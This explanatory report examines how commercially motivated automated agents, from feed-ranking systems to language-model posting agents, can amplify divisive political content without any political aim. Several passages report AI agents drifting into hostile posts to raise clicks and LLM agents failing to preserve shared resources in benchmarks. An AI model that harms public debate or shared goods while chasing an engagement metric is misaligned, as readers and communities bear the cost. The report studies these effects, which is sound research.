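# Political side effects of commercially motivated automated agents

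## What counts as a political side effect of commercial agents?

Many automated systems on the internet exist to win attention, sales or traffic. They rank feeds, place advertisements, run accounts and write posts, and their operators have no political goal. A political side effect is a change in political content, debate or opinion that these systems cause, although nobody optimised them for it.

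A political side effect can be an aggregate effect, meaning an effect of a whole population of agents, which may be large even where each agent's share is negligible. Suppose 10,000 shops and page owners each tell an agent to raise clicks. Each agent publishes ten posts a day, tries different wordings and keeps whatever gets the most clicks. A bakery's agent finds that a joke about the mayor's parking plan gets more clicks than a picture of bread. A gardening page's agent gets a similar result by asking whether newcomers should get allotments. If every agent ends up devoting one post in ten to a contentious topic, the feed carries 10,000 extra contentious posts a day. No owner asked for any of them, and each owner's agent contributes only one a day, or 0.01% of the total.

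Research on AI safety has mostly examined one system at a time, as the survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out. The survey lists several dangers that appear only in groups of agents. Small changes in the agents, or in how they connect, can dramatically alter the group's behaviour. The way people train and select agents can also favour bad behaviour. The bakery case mostly involves selection, since every agent keeps the posts that earn clicks.

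### The agents, and how attention becomes money

In this report, a commercial agent is an automated system, or an account run largely by one, whose operator wants attention, sales or traffic and has no political goal. Five kinds appear repeatedly in the evidence.

Feed-ranking systems decide which posts a user sees first. Most of them work from engagement, meaning measured user reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Someone who lingers for two minutes over a post about a bin strike has engaged with it, whether out of interest or fury. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. X, as Twitter now calls itself, describes a similar design in its current documentation: a model estimates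 the probability of each reaction, and a weighted combination of the estimates gives the post its score. In symbols,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the probability that this user will react in a certain way and each w is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Take made-up weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. A holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A jibe about the mayor with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, and goes on top. Nothing in the formula refers to politics.

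A feed that orders posts in this way is an engagement-based feed. It treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Economists call a preference inferred from behavior a revealed preference, and it can differ from a stated preference, which is what users say they want. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking system picked for them.

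Advertising systems choose which advertisement fills each free slot, usually by auction, to generate the clicks or purchases that advertisers pay for. Bots are accounts run by software, for instance to spread links or supply paid likes. Content farms produce large volumes of cheap material to earn advertising money or platform payments. Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting or selling, with little human direction. They pursue whatever goal the operator has put in their instructions. These kinds overlap a good deal. A content farm may use a language model to write its posts and bots to spread them, while depending on a feed-ranking system for its audience.

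Advertisers supply most of the money. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Some of this money goes to the people who post. According to *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026), Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025 through an invitation-only programme that pays more for posts that get more engagement. Other operators use a free Facebook page to send readers to their own websites, where they earn money from advertisements placed by Google's AdSense service. Shops make money by selling goods to the people who visit. Platforms refuse to pay for some content, but within those rules the payment does not depend on what an argument is about or who wins it.

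Economists would call the resulting quarrels an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those whose choice produces it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of pollution. A factory owner considers the cost of production but not the harm to the family living near the smokestack, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for that harm too. Similarly, the bakery pays for the agent and gets the clicks, but its neighbours have to read a more quarrelsome feed.

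The comparison explains why no single owner has a reason to stop, but it does not show how large the effect is or whether it is bad. Helbling's externalities include benefits, such as research that helps other firms. Similarly, a joke about parking might bring people to a council meeting. There is also no agreed unit for measuring damage to a debate.

### Three cases that the evidence often mixes

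**Politics as a lure.** Some operators choose political material because it attracts an audience they can make money from. For example, *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), from the research group Center for the Study of Organized Hate, describes at least 500 Facebook pages, with a combined 2.8 million followers, and 39 websites posing as American news outlets. The pages used hostile posts about Muslims and immigrants to draw readers to sites that earn money through AdSense. They also ran death hoaxes and celebrity gossip, which suggests that politics was one of several subjects they used to attract readers.

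Similar operations exist elsewhere. In *Hate for profit* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, traced anti-migrant messages about the United Kingdom to a commercial network in Sri Lanka. Cinque describes "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post in groups supporting the Australian party One Nation without really knowing who its leader, Pauline Hanson, is.

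The statement that "none of them targets discourse" fits these operators only in part. They may not care who wins an election, but they choose their subject because it makes people angry. The actors are also largely human. Facebook disclosed administrator locations for 119 pages, and CSOH found that 56 of those pages had at least one administrator in Cambodia. These data don't show how much of the work the people running the pages hand to software.

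A system can produce political effects as a by-product of optimising for something else, without anyone choosing them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and compared the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Such comparisons measure algorithmic amplification, which is the extra exposure that content gets from a ranked feed compared with a baseline, usually a chronological feed. The tweets in the engagement-based feed were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents.

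The commercial agent in that study was the ranking system, which only selected among tweets written by all sorts of people and accounts. The description fully fits this system's aims, and it fits the bakery's agent too. The case becomes more complicated when a company reads such an audit and leaves its weights unchanged, because it then knows about the political effect even though it still has no political goal.

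Commercial agents might affect politics even if they post only about products. If retailers' systems bid up the price of advertising slots, a small political campaign may drop out of the auction. Product posts could also push the notice of a council meeting so far down the feed that nobody reaches it. Bots that click and like posts in order to sell things also feed false data to the ranking system, which may then wrongly predict what people want to read, including about politics.

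This case fits the description best, since neither the goal nor the output has anything to do with politics, but it also has the weakest evidence. Meta's average price per advertisement rose 12% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether any political advertiser bought less advertising. The closest evidence for crowding comes from a security study of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) recorded spam there peaking at about 5,000 posts in a minute. Spam at that rate could clearly bury a conversation, but this doesn't establish that it has ever buried a political one.

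### How an influence operation differs

Facebook's *Threat Report* defines influence operations as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal". In 2020, for example, the American marketing firm Rally Forge used fake profiles to pose as ordinary citizens on behalf of the campaigning group Turning Point USA (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*). Operations are classified here by their purpose, so this one counts as political rather than commercial, even though Rally Forge was paid to run it.

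Meta makes roughly the same distinction when it removes networks of fake accounts. It uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) for networks with a strategic goal, while its investigators use "financially motivated operations" (FMOs) for those run for profit.

Appel and colleagues concede that it can be hard to tell whether a network's operators wanted money or influence, and that an operator might build up accounts for profit and later sell them to someone with a political use for them. Partly for this reason, they studied both kinds of network together, as "deceptive online networks". Motive matters more to anyone trying to assign responsibility than to readers, who have no way of knowing it and may react to a post in the same way whatever it was.

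### How much of this is automatic?

Automation ranges from a person who writes every post and uses software only to schedule them, to a ranking system that orders millions of posts without anyone looking at any single decision. Much of the evidence on political content produced for profit comes from cases closer to the first.

Language-model agents fall somewhere in between, and a person's written instructions still shape most of those in use. 10a Labs found that on Moltbook, files written by people determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency". But once the agents are running, they post continuously and respond to one another, which can produce results that no single person controls.

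The wording of an instruction can therefore change which case an agent falls under. An agent told to "raise clicks" may produce political content as a by-product, whereas one told to "raise clicks with posts about migrants" is using politics to attract clicks. Many owners will probably fall between these cases, because they will notice in a weekly report that quarrels are doing well and leave the agent running.

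For the same reason, findings about people do not automatically apply to agents. The Cambodian pages show what some people will do for advertising money. A language-model agent with the same incentive might do the same thing, or its training might prevent it, and only a study of such agents can show which.

### Three things to show separately

A claim that commercial agents have changed politics bundles together three claims, and few studies test more than one or two of them.

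The first is that content changed. A count of political posts cannot establish this without a baseline. Milli and colleagues used the chronological feed as their baseline, which held constant the accounts each user had chosen to follow.

Another claim is that people were affected. To test it, researchers often measure affective polarisation, which means dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. A voter who agrees with half of the other party's programme but would not want one of its supporters as a neighbour is affectively polarised.

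Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this on 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. For a week, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), participants who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. This kind of content therefore does affect how people feel about the other party, at least slightly and for a short time. But because the researchers changed the feeds themselves, the experiment doesn't show how much of the content was there because of commercial agents.

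The hardest claim to establish is that the agents caused the change. Appel and colleagues had unusually good data on who had seen posts from two profit-seeking networks, and people who had seen them were worse at telling true information from false. Most of the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between people. Republicans over 45 who distrusted the media, for instance, were more likely both to click on one network's posts and to doubt the 2020 election result. The researchers warn against treating the data as proof that the posts had an effect or that they had none.

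Lawyers often use the but-for test for causation, which asks whether the effect would have happened without a given actor. In the invented case, removing the bakery's agent still leaves 9,999 of the feed's 10,000 extra quarrels, so the bakery seems to have caused almost nothing, and the same is true of every other owner. Removing all the agents might make the feed much calmer, but it might not if the owners went back to writing their own posts and found that jokes about the mayor do better than posts about bread.

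## How can agents with no political aim change political discourse?

A population of agents can shift a political debate without sharing any purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, gives an imagined example in which moderation bots on a large social network gradually change users' political views, although each bot only raises engagement or filters out unwanted content. Hammond and colleagues suggest describing such a group as if it had a goal whenever that helps to predict its behavior. They call the discussion speculative, and they knew of no risky case involving advanced AI agents.

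Agents don't need a collective goal to have political side effects, because five simpler mechanisms could produce them. Agents keep whatever behaviour earns the most money. Owners who restrain their agents lose out to competitors who don't. Ranking systems count fake engagement as real interest. Commercial material crowds out other material. Agents built on the same models or tools may share the same bias.

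### Keeping whatever earns most

Imagine that the agents in a town publish some neutral posts and some angry political ones. The numbers here are invented. Neutral posts earn 2.0 clicks per 100 views and political posts earn 2.6. After each round the agents adjust their output, so that each style's share grows in proportion to its return. If p is the political share in one round, the share in the next round is

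p′ = 2.6p / [2.6p + 2.0(1 − p)]

If 5% of posts are political, that share rises to 6.4% after one round, a change hardly anyone would notice. But every round multiplies the ratio of political to neutral posts by 1.3, so the share reaches about 42% after 10 rounds and 91% after 20. The growth depends heavily on the size of the advantage, and if political posts earned only 5% more than neutral ones, their share after 20 rounds would be about 12%.

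The calculation also assumes that the hundredth angry post about parking gets as many clicks per view as the first, but audiences probably tire of such posts. Suppose instead that political posts get 2.6 − 1.5p clicks per 100 views, where p is their share of all posts. The share then settles at 40%, where political posts get 2.0 clicks per 100 views, the same as neutral posts.

| Rounds | Political share, constant return | Political share, falling return |
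|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 42% | 25% |
| 20 | 91% | 37% |
| Long run | Approaches 100% | 40% |

Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a behaviour depends on how common it already is. In the example, it limits the political share, but the share still ends up eight times as high as it started. The return would have to fall eight times as steeply to hold the share at 5%.

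Agents with small audiences may also struggle to learn which style gets more clicks. A post with 200 views gets about four clicks if it is neutral and five if it is political, a difference that chance can easily hide. An agent would need roughly 10,000 views of each style to detect it reliably. A single bakery might take years to collect that many, but a platform could do it in a day, as could a company that sells the same marketing agent to thousands of shops and pools their results.

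Advertisers could stop this process by avoiding political content. Political posts earn less per view than neutral ones once a click on them is worth less than about 77% of a click on a neutral post (the ratio of their click rates, 2.0 to 2.6). An agent told to maximise revenue would then drop political posts, but one told to maximise clicks would continue, and its owner would earn less.

There is some evidence that engagement affects the tone people use online. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million tweets that members of parliament in the United Kingdom, Spain and Greece posted in 2021, and found that engagement with positive and negative messages influenced the tone of their later posts. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with negative messages, while government politicians responded more to positive signals. These were human politicians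 with political goals, and an agent that only counts clicks may respond quite differently.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar loop among video creators. Participants whose ideologies changed in more extreme ways watched videos with strong markers of anger and grievance more consistently. The paper's explanation is that YouTube rewards creators for attention, creators respond with more emotional videos, and viewers reward them again. This is plausible, but people who are already growing angrier may simply look for angrier videos.

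### Why restraint costs money

An owner who dislikes this can tell the agent to stop, but will lose attention to competitors whose agents continue. Suppose two bakeries divide a town's attention in proportion to their clicks, using the same invented figures. While both post about bread, each gets half. If one switches to angry jokes about the mayor, it gets 57% (2.6 out of 4.6) and the other gets 43%. If the second bakery then switches too, each gets half again, and the town has twice as many angry jokes as when only one bakery was telling them.

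This is a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. Unlike selection, it can trap owners who understand what is happening. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou tested how language models respond to such competition.

The externality can be much larger than the owner's gain. Suppose a joke brings in £1 of extra profit and irritates 5,000 readers, each of whom would pay a tenth of a penny to avoid it. Together, the readers lose £5. The owner, who is one of them, gains £1 and loses only a tenth of a penny, so he or she publishes the joke. If the readers enjoyed the joke by the same amount instead, the bakery would publish too few jokes.

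When audiences tire of political posts, the owners lose the extra clicks. In the example where the political share settles at 40%, the average post earns 2.0 clicks per 100 views, the same as if nobody posted about politics. The average would be highest, at 2.06, if the political share were 20%. The owners go past that point because each additional political post makes the audience less patient with everyone else's.

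Patience of this kind is a shared resource, like a fishing ground, and researchers have tested how language-model agents manage such resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a benchmark called GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave agents running on 15 models a lake to fish, a pasture to graze or pollution to control. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. Cooperation also depended on the model in an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined.

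Those models are now two years old, and neither experiment involved politics or an audience. The results show that agents can ruin something they share without anyone telling them to, but not how often they would do so on a social network.

Readers can limit the race for engagement by refusing to read low-quality posts. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and how much in "gaming tricks" such as sensational language. Both raise engagement, but tricks require less investment for the same increase. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, and they ignore a post if reading it would leave them worse off than doing something else.

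A creator in this model can't rely on tricks alone, because each trick puts readers off somewhat and the creator has to make up for it with quality. Posts with more tricks therefore tend to have higher quality, and Immorlica and colleagues found the same correlation in a Twitter dataset. In the model, average quality can even fall when tricks become harder to use, because creators then use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them.

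In the model, a content farm that posted only bait would lose its readers, which is mildly good news. But this result depends on the generous assumption that readers know how good a post is before they open it, and clickbait works largely because real readers don't. Even under that assumption, ranking by engagement can leave readers worse off than recommending acceptable posts at random.

### The platform's own incentive

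A platform could change these rewards by ranking posts differently, but it may not want to. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* that a platform funded by advertising can profit from showing content that harms its users.

In their model, each user chooses how much time q to spend on the platform so as to maximise

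u(q, h) − w(1 + a)q

where u is the benefit the user gets, h is the fraction of harmful content, a is the amount of advertising and w is the cost of the user's time. More harmful content makes the user worse off overall. It can nevertheless make an additional minute on the platform more attractive, in which case economists say that harmful content and time are complements. Someone halfway through a furious argument may regret having started it and still want to read the next reply.

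The platform has to weigh longer visits against lost users. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each spend 60 minutes a day on a platform, 6,000 minutes in total. Harmful content raises the daily time to 70 minutes for each person who stays. If eight people leave, the total rises to 6,440 minutes and the platform can show more advertisements. If 20 leave, the total falls to 5,600 minutes and the platform has a reason to remove the harmful content.

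Advertisers can also affect whether showing harmful content is profitable. In their appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues multiply the platform's advertising by a term p(h), which works like a price per advertisement and can vary with the amount of harmful content. If advertisers pay much less to appear beside such content, longer visits may not make up for the lost revenue. The appendix also shows that an advertising-funded platform may find it profitable to show harmful posts and publicly remove some of them, for instance because users enjoy seeing rule-breakers punished. A platform's removals are therefore poor evidence that its feed avoids harmful posts.

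Subscriptions mostly remove a platform's incentive to show harmful content, because people pay less for a service that makes them worse off. The exception is a platform where each user benefits from others' activity. If harmful content makes everyone on it more active, it may raise what people will pay.

The model works only if people spend more time on a platform when its content gets nastier, and a field experiment found that they do. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which randomly hid rude or hostile posts and comments from some participants on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, and hiding this material cut daily time on Facebook by about 9%, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). A combined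 index of engagement on all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is small.

Participants spent some of the time they would have spent on the platform on other social media, such as Reddit. A platform that hid these posts would therefore lose some of its audience to competitors. The participants were ordinary human users, and the hidden posts could be about anything, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly political content attracts people. It also provides little evidence about the effects of changing the whole platform, because everyone else would then see and write different things too.

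Engaging content may be harmful in some respects and useful in others. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that curbing toxic content had psychological costs, which they put at about $158 per treated participant. Increased loneliness may be one reason. A calmer feed may therefore not be better for everyone, although the finding concerns users' wellbeing and not the quality of public debate.

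More competition between platforms won't necessarily help. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a smaller rival. Only some users are careful, meaning they consider the harm when they choose a platform. If few users are careful, the dominant platform gives up on them and shows everyone else as much harmful content as it can. If many are careful, it shows less to keep them. Between these extremes, users can be worse off with a rival than with a monopoly, because the rival makes careful users more expensive to keep.

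All of this theory defines harmful content as material that holds people's attention while making them worse off. Some political posts may fit that definition, and Milli and colleagues' finding that users didn't prefer the political tweets Twitter picked for them is some evidence that they do. But a report of a hospital closure might also hold people's attention and upset them, and a town's political debate would be unlikely to improve if residents never heard about the closure.

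### False engagement

Machines produce some of the clicks, likes and shares that ranking systems count. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022) explains that these systems favour popular posts because platforms use popularity as a proxy for quality, and that this has created a market for fake popularity. "Like farms", for example, sell likes for Facebook pages.

When a shop buys likes for a post, the ranking system may predict from them that other people will like it too and move the post up. More real people then see it and click, and their clicks support the original prediction. *The science of fake news* (2023) describes bots that like and share content partly to manipulate these predictions, though its examples include bots used in election campaigns, which are not commercial agents.

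*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet et al., 2025) presents a model that shows how much influence a few active accounts can have. Each click on a news item adds 1 to its popularity, and the platform adds a bonus η if the user also "highlights" the item, for example by liking or sharing it. More popular items appear higher in the list, where more people click on them.

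In the model's most extreme setting, the bonus for a highlight (η) is 100, so a click with a highlight counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks. Twenty bots that click and highlight a post would then add as much to its score as 2,020 people who click without highlighting. Real platforms may use much smaller bonuses, and the model doesn't include bots, but the same arithmetic would apply to any bot that the platform failed to detect.

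The study by D'Ignazi and colleagues concerns people. In its data, users with more extreme views engaged more actively, so a ranking bonus for active engagement gave their choices extra weight. Moderate users then saw the items those users preferred more prominently and clicked on them more often. The researchers ran simulations with 250 artificial users at a time and tested the result on hundreds of human participants. Combining a strong bonus with strong personalisation led people to more extreme and more polarised news than a neutral ranking did. The experiment measured what people clicked on, not whether they changed their minds.

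Personalisation also affects how far false engagement spreads. The model keeps separate rankings for left, centre and right users, and multiplies the weight of clicks from outside each group by 1 − λ. A bot's clicks therefore count equally in all three rankings when λ is 0, but only in the ranking for the group the system assigns it to when λ is 1. At λ = 1, a like farm whose accounts were all classified as centrist would have no effect on what left-wing or right-wing users see.

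False engagement from commercial bots favours political content if the bots, to pass as ordinary people, also like whatever is already popular, since heated political posts are often popular. If the bots instead spread their likes evenly over all posts, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Bots that like only posts about shoes and handbags may push political posts down.

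### Crowding out

Product posts can make a council notice harder to find, and how much harder depends on how the feed selects posts. Suppose a feed shows a reader 50 posts a day, chosen at random from 1,000, and one of the 1,000 announces a council meeting. The reader has a 5% chance of seeing the announcement that day. If agents add 9,000 posts about shoes, the chance falls to 0.5%, even though no posts have been removed.

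Real feeds don't choose posts at random. If the ranking system puts all 9,000 shoe posts at the bottom, the reader sees the same 50 posts as before. The number of posts matters most in feeds with little ranking, such as a list of the newest posts. In an engagement-based feed, agents crowd out other material only if the system predicts that their posts will get more engagement. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of artificial activity on social media, states that AI content farming suppresses human work in ranked feeds. It doesn't measure how much human material has disappeared from view or whether any of it was political.

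Competition from AI can also change what people choose to produce. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models producers who spread out across a range of tastes and decide how much to invest in what the paper calls vertical emphasis. Economists usually use "vertical" to describe qualities that all customers value, such as accuracy, rather than a slant that suits only some of them. If the AI is only moderately reliable, producers cut their prices but don't change their content. If it is highly reliable, it draws away the readers whom existing producers serve least well, and producers change their vertical emphasis but not their position on the range of tastes.

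In this model, AI may lead a newspaper to produce less of the work that readers across the political spectrum value, without pushing it to the left or right. The effect is smaller in markets with many producers, because they already cater to particular tastes and there is less of that work to lose. A town with one local newspaper might therefore lose more than a national market with dozens.

Paying creators might not prevent AI from displacing their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that trains an AI on creators' work and sells both their work and the AI's. When the platform pays creators for the training data, it no longer needs to protect their sales to keep them contributing, so it can raise the price of their work and steer customers towards the AI's. Most social media posts are free to read, so the model applies more directly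 to paid news and entertainment than to social media feeds.

Crowding out can also calm a debate. If pictures of bread displace insults about the mayor, people pay less attention to politics, and the remaining discussion may be more civil. Selection and crowding out can therefore have opposite effects, and the number of commercial posts doesn't show which is stronger.

### Agents that lean the same way

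If 10,000 agents made unrelated mistakes, most of the political effects would cancel out. One bakery's agent might write jokes that lean left and another's might write jokes that lean right, so the average would be close to neutral. But agents that share a model or a tool may make similar mistakes, and those effects would cancel out less.

To see how much this matters, give each agent's posts a score for political slant, with zero as neutral. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far a typical agent strays from neutral, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents. If ρ is 0, one agent's slant gives no clue to another's, and if it is 1 they always move together. The variance of the average of N agents combines N individual variances with the covariances of N(N − 1) pairs:

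[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Adding agents shrinks the first term inside the brackets but not the second. With 10,000 agents and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01 if the agents are independent, but about 0.32 if ρ is 0.1. In the second case, the average varies as much as the average of 10 independent agents would, and raising the number of agents to a million makes almost no difference.

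A correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Leading models are so expensive to develop that many agents run on the same few, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such agents may share biases and weaknesses. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping data. And a marketing tool that finds that angry posts get clicks may give every shop that uses it the same advice at the same time.

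Researchers call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can benefit each user while making society worse off. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) applies this result to writing. Studies cited in the paper found that help from language models makes people's expression, ideas and style more alike. In the paper's own model, giving each writer a personalised assistant can preserve variety under some conditions. Shop owners who write their own instructions might have a similar effect.

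It is difficult to measure how much of the similarity comes from shared technology. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare. If 1,000 agents all post about a bin strike, they may be repeating the same habit or responding to a real strike. An estimate of ρ that ignores the news would be too high.

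The formula also does not show whether the slant will be to the left or the right. Correlation makes a large slant in either direction more likely, but two large groups of agents built on models with opposite biases might still balance each other. Even then, only the slant would cancel, so a feed with 500 insults aimed at each party would still contain 1,000 insults.

Shared reactions can also make discourse change faster. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to the market and to one another. Later studies concluded that the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Agents that all follow the same list of trending topics could similarly turn a minor local row into the main subject of a feed within minutes, before any of their owners saw it.

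## Which political content do engagement-based feeds promote?

Most of these mechanisms work through the feed, so their political effect depends on which posts the feed promotes. Agents competing for clicks would learn to write posts of that kind. Several research teams have tested what ranking systems promote, mostly by comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones. The commercial agent in their studies is the ranking system. The studies classify posts by tone, topic or party and don't separate human authors from automated ones, so the results show what any author stands to gain, including a content farm or a small business's automated agent.

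### How X scores a post

X published much of its ranking code in March 2023. When a user opens the For You feed, the system collects about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). A simple model discards the weaker candidates. A neural network then predicts how the user will react to the rest, and the system ranks them by a weighted sum of these predictions. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

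In August 2026 X published new weights, which cut the value of a reply to 5.0. The example below uses invented probabilities and assumes the other two weights stayed the same.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | Score with a reply weight of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.255 | 0.170 |
| Jibe about the mayor | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.325 | 0.155 |

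The old weights rank the jibe above the photograph, although people are four times as likely to like the photograph, and the new weights reverse that order. An agent that tests different wordings could detect this change without reading the code, because its provocative posts would get fewer views afterwards.

Other platforms measure engagement differently. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 press report that TikTok's system predicted likes, comments and how long a user would watch a video.

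### The amplification ratio

Researchers often express algorithmic amplification as a percentage, based on how common a type of post is in each feed:

amplification ratio = (share in ranked feed ÷ share in baseline feed − 1) × 100%

If insults make up 4% of someone's chronological feed and 5% of their ranked feed, the ratio is +25%. A ratio of zero means that the ranking makes no difference, and a negative ratio means that it shows less of the material.

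Huszár and colleagues introduced the measure in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022), working with Twitter's researchers. The experiment randomly assigned about two million users to a chronological feed. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. Outside researchers cannot repeat such an experiment without the platform's help. The result also describes an earlier Twitter, which has since changed its owner, name and ranking system.

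Outsiders usually record both feeds for the same person instead. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a version of the ratio that counts only posts from accounts the person follows. If those accounts publish 1,000 posts and 100 reach the user's screen, the overall chance of a post appearing is 10%. If left-wing accounts wrote 200 of the 1,000 and 30 of those appeared, their posts had a 15% chance, an amplification of 50%. Other studies compare the whole ranked feed, including posts from strangers, with the chronological one, so their ratios combine the effect of ranking with the effect of adding strangers' posts.

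A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. People follow accounts that the ranked feed introduced to them, and users learn to write the kind of posts it promotes, as Milli and colleagues point out. If ranking made everyone on a platform angrier, both feeds would contain more angry posts, and the ratio could still be close to zero.

### Anger and hostility

The audits' findings are most consistent on tone. In Milli and colleagues' 2023 study of Twitter, participants rated tweets from both of their feeds in random order. Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.75 among political tweets. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) The engagement-based feed's political tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.37 standard deviations. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar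 results, so the participants' biases probably don't explain the pattern. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, reached a similar result on X without human participants. In November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts for research rather than commercial purposes, each controlled by the language model GPT-4o. Each agent played one of 14 invented people, whose ages, home towns and political outlooks came from census and survey data. It read both feeds every day and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

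| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all test accounts | Left-leaning test accounts | Right-leaning test accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

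*Statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Toxic posts have the highest ratio, but they rise only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Political posts have a much lower ratio but rise from 38% to about 43%, a bigger change in what the user sees. The accounts were all new and ran in the weeks after a presidential election began dominating the platform, so the levels may differ for established users at quieter times.

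TikTok showed both Democratic and Republican test accounts more videos attacking the other party than videos supporting their own, according to *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 323 week-long tests over 27 weeks with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, and then watched whatever TikTok recommended.

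Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, found that toxic and partisan videos drew more engagement in a sample of 51,680 political videos. This doesn't establish that such videos spread because people react to them more, since a video that TikTok shows to more people will also collect more likes. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (2025) notes that researchers can't separate reaction from exposure without knowing how many people saw each post. Ibrahim and colleagues had view counts, and found that attack videos had more likes in total but about the same engagement per view as supportive videos. The higher totals may therefore be partly a result of TikTok's recommendations.

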